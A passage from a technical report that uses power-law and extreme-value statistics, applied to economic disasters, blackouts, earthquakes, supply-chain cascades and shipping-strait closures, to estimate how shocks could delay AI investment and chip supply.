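the ratio of normal consumption or GDP to its level in the disaster. A fall of 50% gives z = 2, a fall of 75% gives z = 4 and a fall of 90% gives z = 10. As b approaches 1, z grows without limit. Because they rounded to the nearest per cent, their threshold was really a fall of 9.5%, or z = 1.105.

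They first modelled all the falls above this threshold with a single power law. They wrote the density as z^−(α + 1), so adding 1 to their exponents gives the convention used here. Their estimates of 6.27 for consumption and 6.86 for GDP become α = 7.27 and α = 7.86. These tails are thin for a power law, and they were too thin to fit the data, because the model predicted far fewer very large falls than had occurred.

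They then fitted a double power law, which has one exponent below a cut-off and another above it. The best cut-off was a fall of 27.5% for consumption, with 22 disasters above it, and 32% for GDP, with 21. In the convention used here, the exponent above the cut-off was 5.16 for consumption (95% confidence interval 3.66 to 7.14) and 4.53 for GDP (3.39 to 7.07). Below the cut-off it was about 11 for both. This model fitted the large falls much better.

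The published abstract gives the upper exponent as "around 4", while Barro and Jin's 2009 version gives it as near 5, with an interval of 3.5 to 7. The estimate is the same in both, but the notation differs. This report follows the 2009 version, in which Barro and Jin wrote the density as z^−α.

### From a 10% fall to a 50% fall

Under the single power law, the chance that a contraction of at least 10% turns out to be at least 50% is, for consumption,

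(2/1.105)^−6.27 ≈ 0.024.

Mistaking 6.27 for the density exponent and subtracting 1 from it would give 4.4%, nearly twice the correct answer. Under the double power law, about 22.3% of the contractions exceed the cut-off at z = 1.38, and a share (2/1.38)^−4.16 ≈ 0.214 of those reach z = 2, so about 4.8% of all the contractions reach z = 2. The table repeats the calculation for larger falls.

| Fit | α | Chance of at least 50% | Chance of at least 75% | Chance of at least 90% |
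|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, consumption | 7.27 | 2.4% | 0.03% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Single, GDP | 7.86 | 1.7% | 0.015% | 1 in 3,700,000 |
| Double, consumption | 5.16 above the cut-off | 4.8% | 0.27% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Double, GDP | 4.53 above the cut-off | 4.6% | 0.39% | 1 in 6,400 |

The fits' estimates of the chance of a 50% fall, which is within the range of the data, differ by less than a factor of three, but their estimates for a 90% fall, which is worse than any in the record, differ by a factor of several hundred. Uncertainty about the exponent widens the range further. For consumption, the estimated chance of a 50% fall varies from 2.3% to 8.3% across the upper exponent's confidence interval, with the cut-off and the share of contractions above it held fixed.

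Barro and Jin also tried a higher threshold, a fall of 14.5%. The upper exponent for consumption barely changed, but the one for GDP rose from 4.53 to 5.77. Under the new GDP fit, about 4% of the original contractions would still reach 50%, while the chance of a 90% fall drops from 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 55,000. An arbitrary choice of threshold can change the estimated probability of the most extreme falls by a factor of eight while barely affecting estimates within the range of the data.

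*Relative Risk Aversion and Power‐Law Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Brzezinski, 2014, *Journal of Applied Econometrics*) re-estimated the model with a more refined fitting method and a more comprehensive data set, and replicated the results. This makes a simple fitting error unlikely. It does less to reduce the uncertainty about the largest contractions, because better data cannot add another event like the Great Depression to the historical record.

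The record may also omit some of the worst disasters, because governments that are collapsing or fighting for survival often stop collecting statistics. Barro and Jin argue that omitting a few very large disasters would bias a fitted exponent only slightly but would badly distort a simple average of the observed losses. Their argument holds if the missing disasters follow the same power law as the recorded ones.

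### Does the fall itself follow a power law?

If z follows a power law, the fall itself, b, has an unusual distribution, with density proportional to (1 − b)^(α − 2). When α is above 2, this density shrinks to zero as the loss approaches 100%. Pueyo (2013), in *Is it a power law distribution?*, tested whether a power law for b would fit better, using 691 contractions of GDP per person in 39 countries, including small ones.

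Pueyo compared a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a curve that has one extra term to let the line bend. The extra term turns the power law into a log-normal distribution cut off at both ends. He then looked for the widest range of contraction sizes in which the extra term raised the likelihood of the data by less than about 1%. That range, 5.3% to 50%, contained 263 contractions, and the power law fitted to them had α = 1.77, with a 90% interval of 1.61 to 1.94.

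Choosing the range in this way almost guarantees that a power law will fit inside it, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. To address this, Pueyo added all the smaller contractions and tested whether a single log-normal could describe the whole set. A double power law did better by a factor of roughly 17,000, after a penalty for its extra parameter. The range still spans only a factor of ten in size, much less than the range of war deaths.

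Pueyo also tested Barro and Jin's single-exponent formula directly. For contractions between 5.3% and 32%, the data were about 1,300 times as likely under a power law for b as under their formula. The 30 contractions above 32% favoured his power law by only two to one, which is too little to decide between the two. His strongest evidence therefore comes from the range where it least undermines Barro and Jin's work, because they had already found that a single power law fits badly and say that the distribution below their cut-off need not follow a power law.

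With an α of 1.77, the tail looks almost as heavy as the one Clauset found for war deaths, where α was 1.53, and the mean would be infinite if the power law continued for ever. The power law cannot do so, because 17% of contractions of at least 10% would then destroy more than the entire economy. Pueyo expects the distribution to bend downwards near the top, and the seven largest contractions are slight evidence that it does.

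The two approaches agree within the range of the data. Eight of Pueyo's contractions exceeded 50%, and his fit implies that about 147 exceeded 10%, so roughly 5% of the contractions above 10% also exceeded 50%. Barro and Jin's double power law gives nearly the same figure. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference to a forecaster who needs only the chance of a 50% fall.

A more serious weakness is that both analyses treat each country's contraction as a separate event, although the world wars and the Great Depression hit many countries at once. The true uncertainty must therefore be wider than the published intervals. The data also describe one country at a time, whereas the money for AI can come from several. If one rich country had a severe depression, investors elsewhere might fill the gap, but they could not if all rich countries had one at the same time.

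### Hanson's argument and the smaller shock that matters for AI

In the Overcoming Bias post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the 2009 estimates to argue that economic downturns do not threaten civilisation. He observes that most of the expected harm from wars, epidemics and earthquakes comes from the largest possible events, and says that a tail that long requires an α of 2 or less. The estimate for economic disasters is near 5, and even the lower end of its interval is 3.5.

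Hanson uses the right boundary for a density exponent, and the double power law for consumption also supports his general point. Contractions of 50% or more account for only about 13% of the summed percentage losses from all contractions of at least 10%, so most of the harm comes from ordinary depressions.

Hanson's conclusion about civilisation is less secure, because it depends on falls of 90% or more and the record contains none. Barro and Jin consider a separate class of "super disasters" with a much heavier tail. If one struck a given country with a probability of 0.01% a year, the chance of seeing none in 5,000 country-years would be about 61%, so their data could easily miss the whole class. Hanson can fairly claim only that the contractions countries have been through show no sign of a tail heavy enough to end civilisation.

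A much smaller shock can be enough to cut off AI investment. For example, if a country spent 2% of its GDP on AI and that spending stopped completely, GDP would fall by 2% if nothing else changed. That contraction would be too small for Barro and Jin's list and would fall below Pueyo's power-law range. Because a collapse in AI funding could appear in the national accounts as only a mild recession, the thin tail of GDP losses gives AI investors little reason to rule one out.

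Estimating this risk requires knowing how falls in AI investment itself are distributed, and a few years of rapid growth provide almost no data on that. The size distribution of firms may also matter. Pueyo mentions the granular theory of economic fluctuations, in which a shock to one very large firm can move a whole economy. If a handful of companies buy most AI chips, trouble at one of them could noticeably cut total investment even in a healthy economy.

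The delay also depends on how long funding stays low. *Recovery from economic disasters* examined 180 disasters in 38 countries over the last two centuries and another 204 in 182 countries since the Second World War. It found that output does not return to its earlier trend soon after a large fall, although its statistical tests could not show whether the loss is permanent or very persistent. Work cited by Barro and Jin found that, on average, about half of the fall in consumption is permanent. A funding shock that begins with a depression may therefore last much longer than one that involves only a market crash.

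### Economic losses or war deaths?

The largest recorded fall in GDP, 74%, corresponds to a z of 3.8, only 3.4 times Barro and Jin's threshold, whereas the deadliest war was about 2,400 times Clauset's. The world wars caused some of the largest contractions, so this gap does not arise simply because economists study milder events. Even a country at war usually keeps growing food and running shops, and national output includes the surviving industries as well as the ruined ones.

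The choice between these records can change the shape of the estimated distribution of delays. Suppose a shock permanently removes a fraction b of the world's AI computing power, after which the stock again doubles every year. The delay in years is then log₂ z, where z = 1/(1 − b), so losing half the stock causes a one-year delay and losing three quarters causes a two-year delay. If z followed the upper tail for consumption, each further year of delay would be 2^4.16, or about 18 times, as rare. Delays would then have an exponential tail, even though z follows a power law. If delays instead followed the same power law as war deaths, doubling the delay would make it only 1.4 times as rare.

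Economic contractions are the better reference class for a loss of AI funding, because investors and lenders respond to the state of the whole economy, though AI investment could fall many times as far as GDP. Contractions are a poor guide to a war that destroys chip plants, since a country can lose an entire industry while its GDP falls by a tenth. War deaths are a better guide to how widely a conflict might spread, but not to how many plants it would hit.

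A forecaster who is unsure which class applies should not average the exponents. Suppose 95% of shocks come from a class with α = 5 and 5% from a heavier-tailed class with α = 1.53, and both classes start at the same threshold in the same unit. The rarer class would produce about 37% of shocks at least twice the threshold and more than 99% of those at least ten times the threshold. Estimates of the largest shocks would therefore depend more on knowing how often the rarer class occurs than on measuring the common one precisely.

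## How natural disasters, power failures and supply disruptions are distributed

Earthquakes, blackouts and closed shipping lanes can cut off chips or electricity directly. Researchers have studied the sizes of all three, but usually with measures that are of little direct use for forecasting AI progress, such as the energy an earthquake releases. Converting from one measure to another can change the tail exponent or remove the power law altogether.

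### Earthquakes and wildfires

Seismologists have known since the 1940s that small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number N of earthquakes a year with a magnitude of at least M satisfies

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more are a tenth as common as those of magnitude 6 or more.

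This looks like an exponential tail, because N falls by a constant factor with each unit of magnitude. But magnitude is a logarithmic scale. The energy E satisfies log₁₀ E = 1.5M + a constant, so each extra unit means about 32 times as much energy. Substituting for M gives

N ∝ E^(−2b/3).

This is the exponent of the survival function, so α = 1 + 2b/3, or about 1.67 when b = 1. The same earthquakes therefore have an exponential tail in magnitude and, if the law holds at every size, an infinite mean in energy. The law can't hold at every size, because faults have finite length. Clauset and colleagues tested a pure power law on 19,302 Californian earthquakes, measured by the amplitude of ground motion, and rejected it. A power law with an exponential cut-off at large sizes fitted much better, which is consistent with such a limit.

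Damage has yet another distribution. If damage grew in proportion to E^c, its survival exponent would be 2b/3 divided by c. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, α would be 1.67 for energy and 2.33 for damage, so only damage would have a finite mean.

The damage an earthquake does depends on where it strikes as well as on its magnitude. A magnitude 8 earthquake under empty ocean may destroy nothing, while a magnitude 6.5 earthquake beneath a cluster of chip plants could stop them all. Damage to a plant also has a limit, since a stronger earthquake can't do more than destroy it. The Gutenberg–Richter law is therefore more useful for estimating how often earthquakes will threaten a chip plant than how much damage they will do. If a region has an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every five years, it should have one of magnitude 7 or more about every 50 years, and engineers can then estimate what each would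 do to the plant.

Wildfire records are closer to records of losses because they give the area burned. Clauset and colleagues examined more than 200,000 fires on American federal land between 1986 and 1996 and found α = 2.2 ± 0.3 for the largest. Their test gave p = 0.05, which rejects the power law under their rule, and a power law with a cut-off again fit better. The tail is heavy over much of its range, but extending the pure power law would exaggerate the largest fires. We can also infer little about AI inputs from burned area unless the fire reaches a power line or an industrial plant.

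### Blackouts and how long they last

Electricity is an AI input, so the distribution of power failures needs less conversion into effects on AI progress. Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of customers who lost power in 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. For the 59 blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers, they found an exponent of α = 2.3 ± 0.3, and the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.62) was consistent with a power law. However, they could not rule out a log-normal, a stretched exponential or even a plain exponential.

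With α = 2.3, about 5% of these blackouts would affect at least 2.3 million customers, ten times the threshold. The record contains about three tail blackouts a year, so one of that size should occur about every six years. That interval would be about three years if α were one standard error lower, and about twelve if it were one standard error higher. The measured tail is useful for blackouts of a few million customers but offers little guidance on the failure of a whole continental grid.

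The number of customers affected also leaves out how long the power was off, which matters more to some users than others. An interruption lasting seconds can ruin silicon wafers during processing, while a data centre with backup generators may keep running for hours or days. Nuclear-safety analysts need to know how long a reactor could be without grid power, and they commonly use a log-normal distribution for the time until power returns.

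The choice of distribution matters most for the longest outages, as it did for the invented delays earlier. Suppose the median outage lasts two hours. About 5% of outages last more than a day if durations are log-normal and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, but only about 0.02% do if durations are exponential. Knowing the typical restoration time is therefore not enough to decide how much fuel to store.

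### How a network can pass on a heavy tail

When a power line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. Several older models of such cascades produce power laws. In the critical branching model, where each failure causes one more on average, the survival exponent is always 1/2, so α = 1.5. In sandpile models, the system drifts towards a state where a small disturbance can set off a collapse of any size. But a failure in these models spreads only to neighbouring parts, whereas an overloaded power line can shift its load to lines far away.

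Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks*, propose a different explanation, in which the network's heavy tail comes from the demands placed on it. Each point in their network has a random weight, which could represent the population of a city. They assume that the weights are independent and have power-law tails with the same exponent. The weights determine how much electricity, traffic or other flow each point needs.

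The model runs in three stages. Planners first set the capacity of each link to suit expected demand. The network then operates normally until a random disruption starts a cascade. Finally, overloaded links may fail and lose capacity, which shifts the flow to the remaining links. This process repeats until the failures stop. A cost function measures the total damage.

Their first result is that a very large cost usually arises because one point has a far larger weight than all the others. Their main theorem then gives the tail of the cost. Suppose that multiplying every weight by ω multiplies the cost by ω^δ. In the density convention, the exponents satisfy

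α_cost = 1 + (α_weight − 1)/δ.

The step from earthquake energy to damage used the same rule, with c in place of δ. The rule in terms of the shape parameter is ξ_cost = δ ξ_weight. The proof requires the cost and the probability of each cascade to change smoothly and predictably as the weights grow. Janicka and colleagues show that models of power transmission, motorway traffic and processing networks can meet these conditions.

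Clauset and colleagues' estimate of α = 2.37 for the populations of American cities allows a rough check. If a blackout's cost is proportional to the number of people affected, then δ = 1 and blackouts should also have α = 2.37, which is close to the measured 2.3. This is only weak support, because the blackout estimate is uncertain enough to fit many other explanations.

Losses measured in customer-hours could have a much heavier tail. Suppose repair crews take twice as long to restore power when twice as many customers lose it. The customer-hours lost would then grow as the square of the number of customers, so δ = 2 and α would fall to about 1.69. For the same blackouts, the mean number of customers affected would be finite, but the mean number of customer-hours lost would be infinite.

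The theorem also implies that stronger lines and better routing usually make large failures rarer without changing the exponent. An upgrade may halve the frequency of very large blackouts, but each doubling in size still makes them only about 2.6 times as rare. The theorem describes the far tail of an idealised network. Real cities are limited in size, and a heatwave can raise demand everywhere at once, which the assumption of independent weights excludes. Above all, the model assumes heavy-tailed demand, so it can explain how a heavy tail in city sizes leads to one in blackout sizes, but it provides no independent evidence that a heavy tail exists.

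### When substitutes fail together

A supply chain can also magnify losses when several firms that could replace one another fail at once. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) simulates such failures and their consequences in a real network of buyers and suppliers, drawn from tax records of 2015 sales between 86,385 firms in Ecuador.

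In the simulation, a firm that stops production deprives its customers of inputs and its suppliers of orders. The harm to customers depends on how hard the firm is to replace, measured as its sales divided by the surviving output of its industry and capped at 1. Suppose a supplier normally accounts for 5% of its industry's output. If other failures leave only a tenth of that output, the supplier's share rises to 50%, and losing it does far more harm.

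For each pair of firms, the researchers divided the loss when both fail together by the sum of the losses when each fails alone. In the part of the network that supplies the shellfish industry, the failure of one cargo handler cuts output by 6.5% and the failure of another cuts it by 0.2%, but the failure of both cuts it by 35%. In the national network, the most extreme pair causes a combined loss of 94% of output, 257 times the sum of the two separate losses.

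Such pairs are rare. Only 0.14% of a random sample of two million pairs had an amplification factor above 4, and most of the strongly amplified pairs did little damage in absolute terms. Amplification raises the average loss from a pair of failures by only 0.71%. To find dangerous combinations, the researchers had to simulate hundreds of firms failing at once and then remove firms until only those responsible for the amplification remained.

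Fialkowski and colleagues fitted a power law to the factors above 4 and found a survival exponent of 1.79, or α = 2.79. Using this as the tail exponent of economic losses would be a mistake, because a pair can have a factor of 100 and still cause a tiny loss. The random sample also gives every pair the same weight, whereas a flood or a war would hit firms that are close together. Estimating a severity distribution would require the probability that each group of firms fails together, which tax records do not contain.

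The size of the simulated losses is also uncertain. The model has no prices, inventories or international trade, and it does not explicitly model firms forming new supply relationships. The researchers say their results may be upper bounds, especially if a cascade takes months to spread. Their more robust finding is that a supply chain can survive the loss of any one firm in a group but collapse when two of them fail. This would matter for an AI input with only two or three suppliers, particularly if one earthquake could hit them all.

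### Closing a shipping passage

Veetil and Vemmarath's *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) models a larger kind of shock, the year-long closure of one of twelve narrow sea passages, such as the Strait of Hormuz or the Panama Canal. The model uses 2019 trade between 87 economies, each divided into 50 sectors. The reported losses are outputs of this model, not measurements from actual closures.

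The calculation begins with the shortest sea route between each pair of economies. If ships can take a detour, the share of trade that survives is D/(D + Δ), where D is the normal distance and Δ is the extra distance. Ships between Taiwan and mainland China normally travel about 200 nautical miles and would have to travel about 300 more to avoid a closed Taiwan Strait, so 40% of that trade survives. Ships from the Persian Gulf have no way around Hormuz, so none of that trade survives by detour. The model then assumes that a tenth of the blocked trade still gets through the closed passage.

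Buyers and sellers then look for other partners in the same sector. No producer can sell more than it did before the closure, and 30% of the displaced trade is lost even if partners are available. The loss is greater at Hormuz because other oil and gas producers have too little output to replace the Gulf's lost exports.

The model then calculates how missing inputs affect production. At the baseline settings, the usefulness of a producer's whole bundle of purchased inputs is

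κ = 1 / Σ (w_r / θ_r),

where w_r is the share of input r in the producer's spending on inputs and θ_r is the fraction of it that still arrives. Suppose one input makes up 10% of the spending and only a tenth of it arrives, while everything else arrives in full. The missing goods are worth 9% of the bundle, but κ falls by 47%, because the producer cannot make full use of the other inputs. Its own workers and machines soften the blow. If purchased inputs account for half of its costs, its output falls by about 31%.

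In the model, a producer that makes less also delivers less to customers and orders less from suppliers. The model repeats these adjustments until they settle, then adds up the lost GDP. Closing the Strait of Hormuz lowers world GDP by about 2.8%, although the goods that normally pass through it are worth only about 1% of world GDP. The United Arab Emirates loses 32% of its GDP, Saudi Arabia 23%, South Korea 10% and Taiwan about 8%. Closing the Panama Canal causes the next largest loss, 0.32% of world GDP.

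To study the tail, Veetil and Vemmarath took each economy's largest loss from any of the twelve closures, and did the same for each sector of each economy. They then applied Clauset and colleagues' fitting procedure to both sets of losses.

| | Economies | Sectors within economies |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in the data | 80 | 3,879 |
| Threshold | 0.8% of GDP | 9.1% of output |
| Losses above the threshold | 76 | 452 |
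| Fitted α | 1.93 | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap p-value | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Power law against log-normal | log-normal ahead, not significantly (p = 0.19) | log-normal ahead (p = 0.08) |
| Power law against exponential | undecided (p = 0.31) | exponential rejected (p = 0.02) |

The bootstrap test rejects the power law for whole economies, so the value of 1.93 should not be used to extrapolate. For sectors, it does not reject the power law, but the log-normal fits better. As with contractions of GDP, neither curve can hold for losses above 100%. The worst-hit sector, crude oil and gas extraction in the United Arab Emirates, loses 91% of its output when Hormuz closes, and under the fitted power law four or five of the 452 sectors would lose more than their entire output.

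The 76 losses describe how the damage from a few closures is spread across economies, and most of the largest come from the same closure of Hormuz. Even a perfect fit to them would therefore not give the severity distribution of shocks. Estimating that distribution would require the probability that each passage closes and how long it stays closed.

The modelled losses also depend on assumptions that the data do not settle. The baseline assumes that trade that has lost its route cannot use the small flow still passing through the strait. Allowing it to do so cuts the world loss from closing Hormuz from 2.8% to 1.0%. Using trade data from other years between 2011 and 2022 gives losses from 2.0% to 5.2%. An earlier version of the study, from July 2026, put the loss at 0.6%. It also found that closing several passages together in East Asia, or around Russia and Europe, would cause a larger loss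 than the sum of the separate closures, whereas the revised version finds that the loss would be slightly smaller than that sum.

Assuming fixed prices also produces some doubtful results. Brunei trades little through Hormuz but loses 16% of its GDP in the model, because Asian refineries that run short of Gulf oil also order less from Brunei. In a real shortage, those refineries would probably compete for Brunei's oil and drive up its price. The model also leaves out inventories and emergency reserves, which would reduce the losses, and trade in finished goods, which would increase them.

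The 2026 closure of Hormuz is a partial check on the baseline, which assumed that the strait would carry a tenth of its usual oil. It carried about a quarter over the first five and a half months. Veetil and Vemmarath use past closures to assess such settings, but they say these closures cannot test the model's GDP losses.

### From these records to AI inputs

In the maritime model, closing the Taiwan and Luzon straits would cost the world only 0.14% of GDP and Taiwan 1.7%. The scenario assumes that ships can still leave Taiwan and sail around the closed area, so these figures don't cover the much larger shock to chip supplies from a blockade of Taiwan's ports or a war that damaged its chip plants.

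The model's sectors are also too broad to reveal a shortage of AI chips. It puts all electronics in one sector and lets buyers replace one country's products with another's, although ordinary electronic parts cannot replace an advanced AI chip. Servers that a company buys as equipment count as final demand, which the model does not change when a strait closes. Helium, which ran short in 2026, is too small a part of its sector for a shortage to show. Of the electronics that the European Union trades overseas by sea or air, 73% by value goes by air, so closing a strait may leave much of the chip trade unaffected even when it badly disrupts chip plants' supplies of fuel and chemicals.

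| Quantity | Status of the heavy tail | What an estimate for AI inputs would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake energy | Measured, with a limit at large sizes | Damage to particular plants and power lines |
| Customers without power | Measured, but an exponential tail remains possible | Duration, and the effect on chip plants and data centres |
| Cost of a cascade in a flow network | Derived from an assumed heavy tail in demand | Evidence about demand and the cost function in a real network |
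| Amplification when two firms fail | Modelled on a recorded supply network | The chance that suppliers of the same AI input fail together |
| Output lost when a sea passage closes | Modelled, with a log-normal fitting better than a power law | The frequency of closures, and data on specific chips and materials |

Blackout data come closest to a direct measurement of how losses of an AI input are distributed, but they cover short interruptions to a grid that engineers can usually repair. Losing chip production for months is the more serious danger, and the evidence on it consists mainly of earthquake frequencies and simulated supply chains. A forecaster can use the simulations to find out which inputs would be hard to replace, but should estimate separately how severe a long loss of chip production would be. Using the 1.67 figure for earthquake energy or the 2.91 figure from the maritime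 model would make that estimate look more precise than either source justifies.

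## Estimating a tail from few observations with extreme value theory

Someone estimating how long a shock could stop chip production may have only a few dozen past disruptions to work with, all smaller than the one in question. Hydrologists have the same problem when they use 50 years of river levels to estimate a once-in-1,000-years flood. Extreme value theory helps because, under fairly general conditions, the largest observations from very different sources follow one family of distributions. That leaves only two or three parameters to estimate, although one of them, ξ, is very hard to determine precisely.

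### Two limit theorems

By the central limit theorem, averages of many observations tend towards a normal distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which dates from 1928 and 1943, is the equivalent for maxima. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, give a modern version. Let M_m be the largest of m independent observations from the same distribution. If there are constants a_m > 0 and b_m for which the rescaled maximum settles down to a stable distribution as m grows, then that distribution must have the form

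Pr{(M_m − b_m)/a_m ≤ y} → exp{−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)}.

The right-hand side is the generalised extreme value distribution, which becomes exp(−e^(−y)) when ξ = 0. Its tail is a power law if ξ is positive, with ξ = 1/(α − 1) as before. The tail is exponential if ξ is zero, and it stops at a finite maximum if ξ is negative.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, covers all observations above a threshold u instead of only the largest. For the same wide class of distributions, as u rises towards the largest possible value,

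Pr(Y − u > x | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), for x > 0,

or e^(−x/σ) when ξ = 0. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ has the same units as the data and depends on the threshold, while ξ is the same as in the theorem for maxima. If σ = ξu, the distribution is an exact power law starting at u. For other values of σ and a positive ξ, it only approaches a power law at large sizes.

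If the exceedances of u follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the exceedances of any higher threshold v do too, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). This property, called threshold stability, lets statisticians extrapolate beyond the largest observation.

*The power law character of off-site power failures* (Arul, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this distribution can arise. Its model assumes that engineers repair each type of fault at a constant rate, so the repair times for any one type are exponential, and that the rates differ between types according to a gamma distribution. Mixing these exponentials produces a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive ξ, because the longest failures come mostly from the few types of fault that take longest to repair.

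### What the theorems assume

The basic forms of both theorems require independent observations. Blackouts and battles often come in clusters, so analysts may keep only the largest event in each cluster. If they count every event in one long crisis separately, they will overestimate how much information they have.

The process must also be stable. In Venice, where the sea has been rising relative to the land, Belzile and Davison let the typical yearly maximum rise linearly over time. Share prices are harder to model because calm and turbulent periods alternate. Massacci (2017), in *Tail Risk Dynamics in Stock Returns*, let both parameters of the generalised Pareto distribution vary over time, and found that the tail risk of large American companies rises more in recessions than that of small ones. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over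 threshold* (2025) addresses a related problem in road safety, where the suitable threshold may depend on how heavy the traffic is.

Such models need far more data than a list of 20 supply shocks provides. Measuring severity in months of lost output removes some of the trend, since a month's output grows with the industry, but it doesn't correct for other changes, such as production moving to fewer plants.

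Finally, the threshold must be high enough for the limit to be a good approximation, and neither theorem specifies how high. Belzile and Davison calculated the ξ that fits best at realistic thresholds for several known distributions. For a log-normal, ξ is zero in the limit, but the best value for the top 1.1% of observations is about 0.25. For the maximum of 9,000 observations, it is still 0.19. An analyst with log-normal data would therefore find a positive ξ and could easily conclude that the tail was a power law. Extreme value theory can't settle the dispute over whether war deaths are log-normal or follow a power law, because both can give a positive ξ over the range of the data.

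Because convergence is slow, the fitted ξ describes sizes near the threshold, and extrapolating it to much larger sizes introduces a bias that nobody can measure from the sample.

### Maxima or exceedances?

Arul and colleagues applied the theorem for maxima to the longest loss of outside power in each year at three Indian nuclear plant sites. They fitted the version of the extreme value distribution with positive ξ to 15 to 20 years of data, then extrapolated to longer periods. They estimated that a 20-hour failure was likely within 15 years at one site, within 50 years at another and within 100 years at the third.

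The method is simple, and Belzile and Davison found that estimates from maxima are generally robust when the model is slightly wrong. But it discards the second-worst event of a bad year, and it works poorly for rare shocks. If shocks above some size arrive as a Poisson process at a rate of one every two years, about 61% of years contain none, so we would learn nothing about large shocks from most of the yearly maxima. The alternative, called peaks over threshold, uses every event above a threshold.

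### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The analyst first chooses the threshold u, which involves the same trade-off as choosing x_min for a power law. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways of making this choice and conclude that none is entirely satisfactory. They suggest keeping at least about 20 exceedances. They doubt that a correct threshold exists, because the ordinary part of a distribution usually turns into the tail gradually.

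Two plots help to check the choice. The mean-excess plot shows, for each candidate threshold v, the average amount by which larger observations exceed v. If the generalised Pareto distribution holds above u and ξ is below 1, this average should be

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ).

The plot should therefore be a straight line above a good threshold. The line is flat when ξ = 0 and has a slope of 1 when ξ = 0.5. When ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, so the plot can't estimate it, even if it looks reasonable.

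A stability plot shows the estimated ξ at each candidate threshold, and the estimates should level off once the threshold is high enough. Neighbouring estimates use mostly the same observations, so they tend to agree even when the model is wrong. The estimates also get noisier as the threshold rises, because fewer observations remain. In their earlier paper, Belzile and Davison fitted the lifetimes of very old Italians above a series of ages. The estimate of ξ was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 for the 3,836 people who reached 105, and 0.06 with a standard error of 0.30 for the 34 who reached 111. The estimates are stable, but the last one is too imprecise to show whether the tail is bounded or heavy.

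Some rules for choosing a threshold don't test whether the model fits. Mokhov's bachelor's thesis, *Statistics of War Casualties* (2019), started at the 99th percentile of war casualties since the year 768 and lowered the threshold for as long as the estimated parameters differed significantly from zero. This gave a threshold of 70,000 casualties and a ξ of 1.3. But a parameter can differ significantly from zero in a model that fits badly, and lowering the threshold adds observations, which shrinks the standard errors, so the rule favours low thresholds. Still, like Clauset's fit, the result implies an infinite mean.

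The next step is to estimate σ and ξ, usually by maximum likelihood. If x₁, …, x_n are the amounts by which the observations exceed u, the analyst looks for the values that maximise

ln L = −n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξx_i/σ).

*Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) notes that this function sometimes has no local maximum in small samples. The fitting program may then fail.

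The last step is to calculate return levels. Let λ be the average number of exceedances a year. The expected number of events a year larger than x is λ multiplied by the probability that an exceedance passes x. Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for x gives the T-year return level:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(λT) when ξ = 0. It is easy to misread this as the worst event to expect in T years. The chance of at least one larger event in that time is about 63%.

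Belzile and Davison's 2026 review applied these steps to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen methods of choosing the threshold, each used with the generalised Pareto distribution, gave u from 13.6 to 53.1 mm of rain a day and ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, though the 100-year levels varied only from 108 to 125 mm. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends a lot on the length of the record. With 139 summers of data, a 100-year level can be estimated without extrapolating beyond the period observed, while most estimates of shocks to AI inputs would require such extrapolation.

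### An invented record of 20 shocks

Suppose that in 40 years there were 20 shocks that each cost the chip industry at least one month of output. These numbers are invented. The threshold is u = 1 month, the rate is λ = 0.5 a year, and the scale is σ = 1 month. For the 100-year level, λT = 50, so

- if ξ = 0, the level is 1 + ln 50 ≈ 4.9 months;
- if ξ = 0.5, it is 1 + 2(√50 − 1) ≈ 13 months;
- if ξ = 1, it is 1 + (50 − 1) = 50 months.

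The last case is the earlier 1/x model with more frequent shocks. Choosing between the three is hard because they imply fairly similar records.

| ξ | Expected shocks of at least 2 months, out of 20 | At least 4 months | At least 10 months | 100-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 4.9 months |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 13 months |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 50 months |

A single shock of ten months would be strong evidence against ξ = 0. But the absence of one would be only weak evidence for ξ = 0, since a record of 20 shocks would contain none that large about 51% of the time if ξ were 0.5 and about 12% of the time if ξ were 1.

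The maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of roughly (1 + ξ)/√n. If the estimate is 0.5 and n is 20, the standard error is 0.34 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.16. That interval includes values of ξ that imply a tail with a fixed maximum (ξ < 0), an exponential tail (ξ = 0) and a power law with an infinite mean (ξ ≥ 1).

With σ held at 1, the ends of this interval give 100-year levels of 3.9 and 80 months. That range is too wide, because a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ. Allowing for this narrows the range to roughly 5 to 45 months, which is still little help to someone deciding how many spare chips to store.

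The rate of events is also uncertain, but this affects the estimate less. Twenty events in 40 years are compatible with a true rate of about 0.31 to 0.77 a year. Across that range, with ξ = 0.5, the 100-year level varies only from 10 to 17 months.

Estimating ξ to within ±0.25 would take about 140 exceedances. Collecting that many would take nearly 280 years at this rate, so waiting for more data is not realistic.

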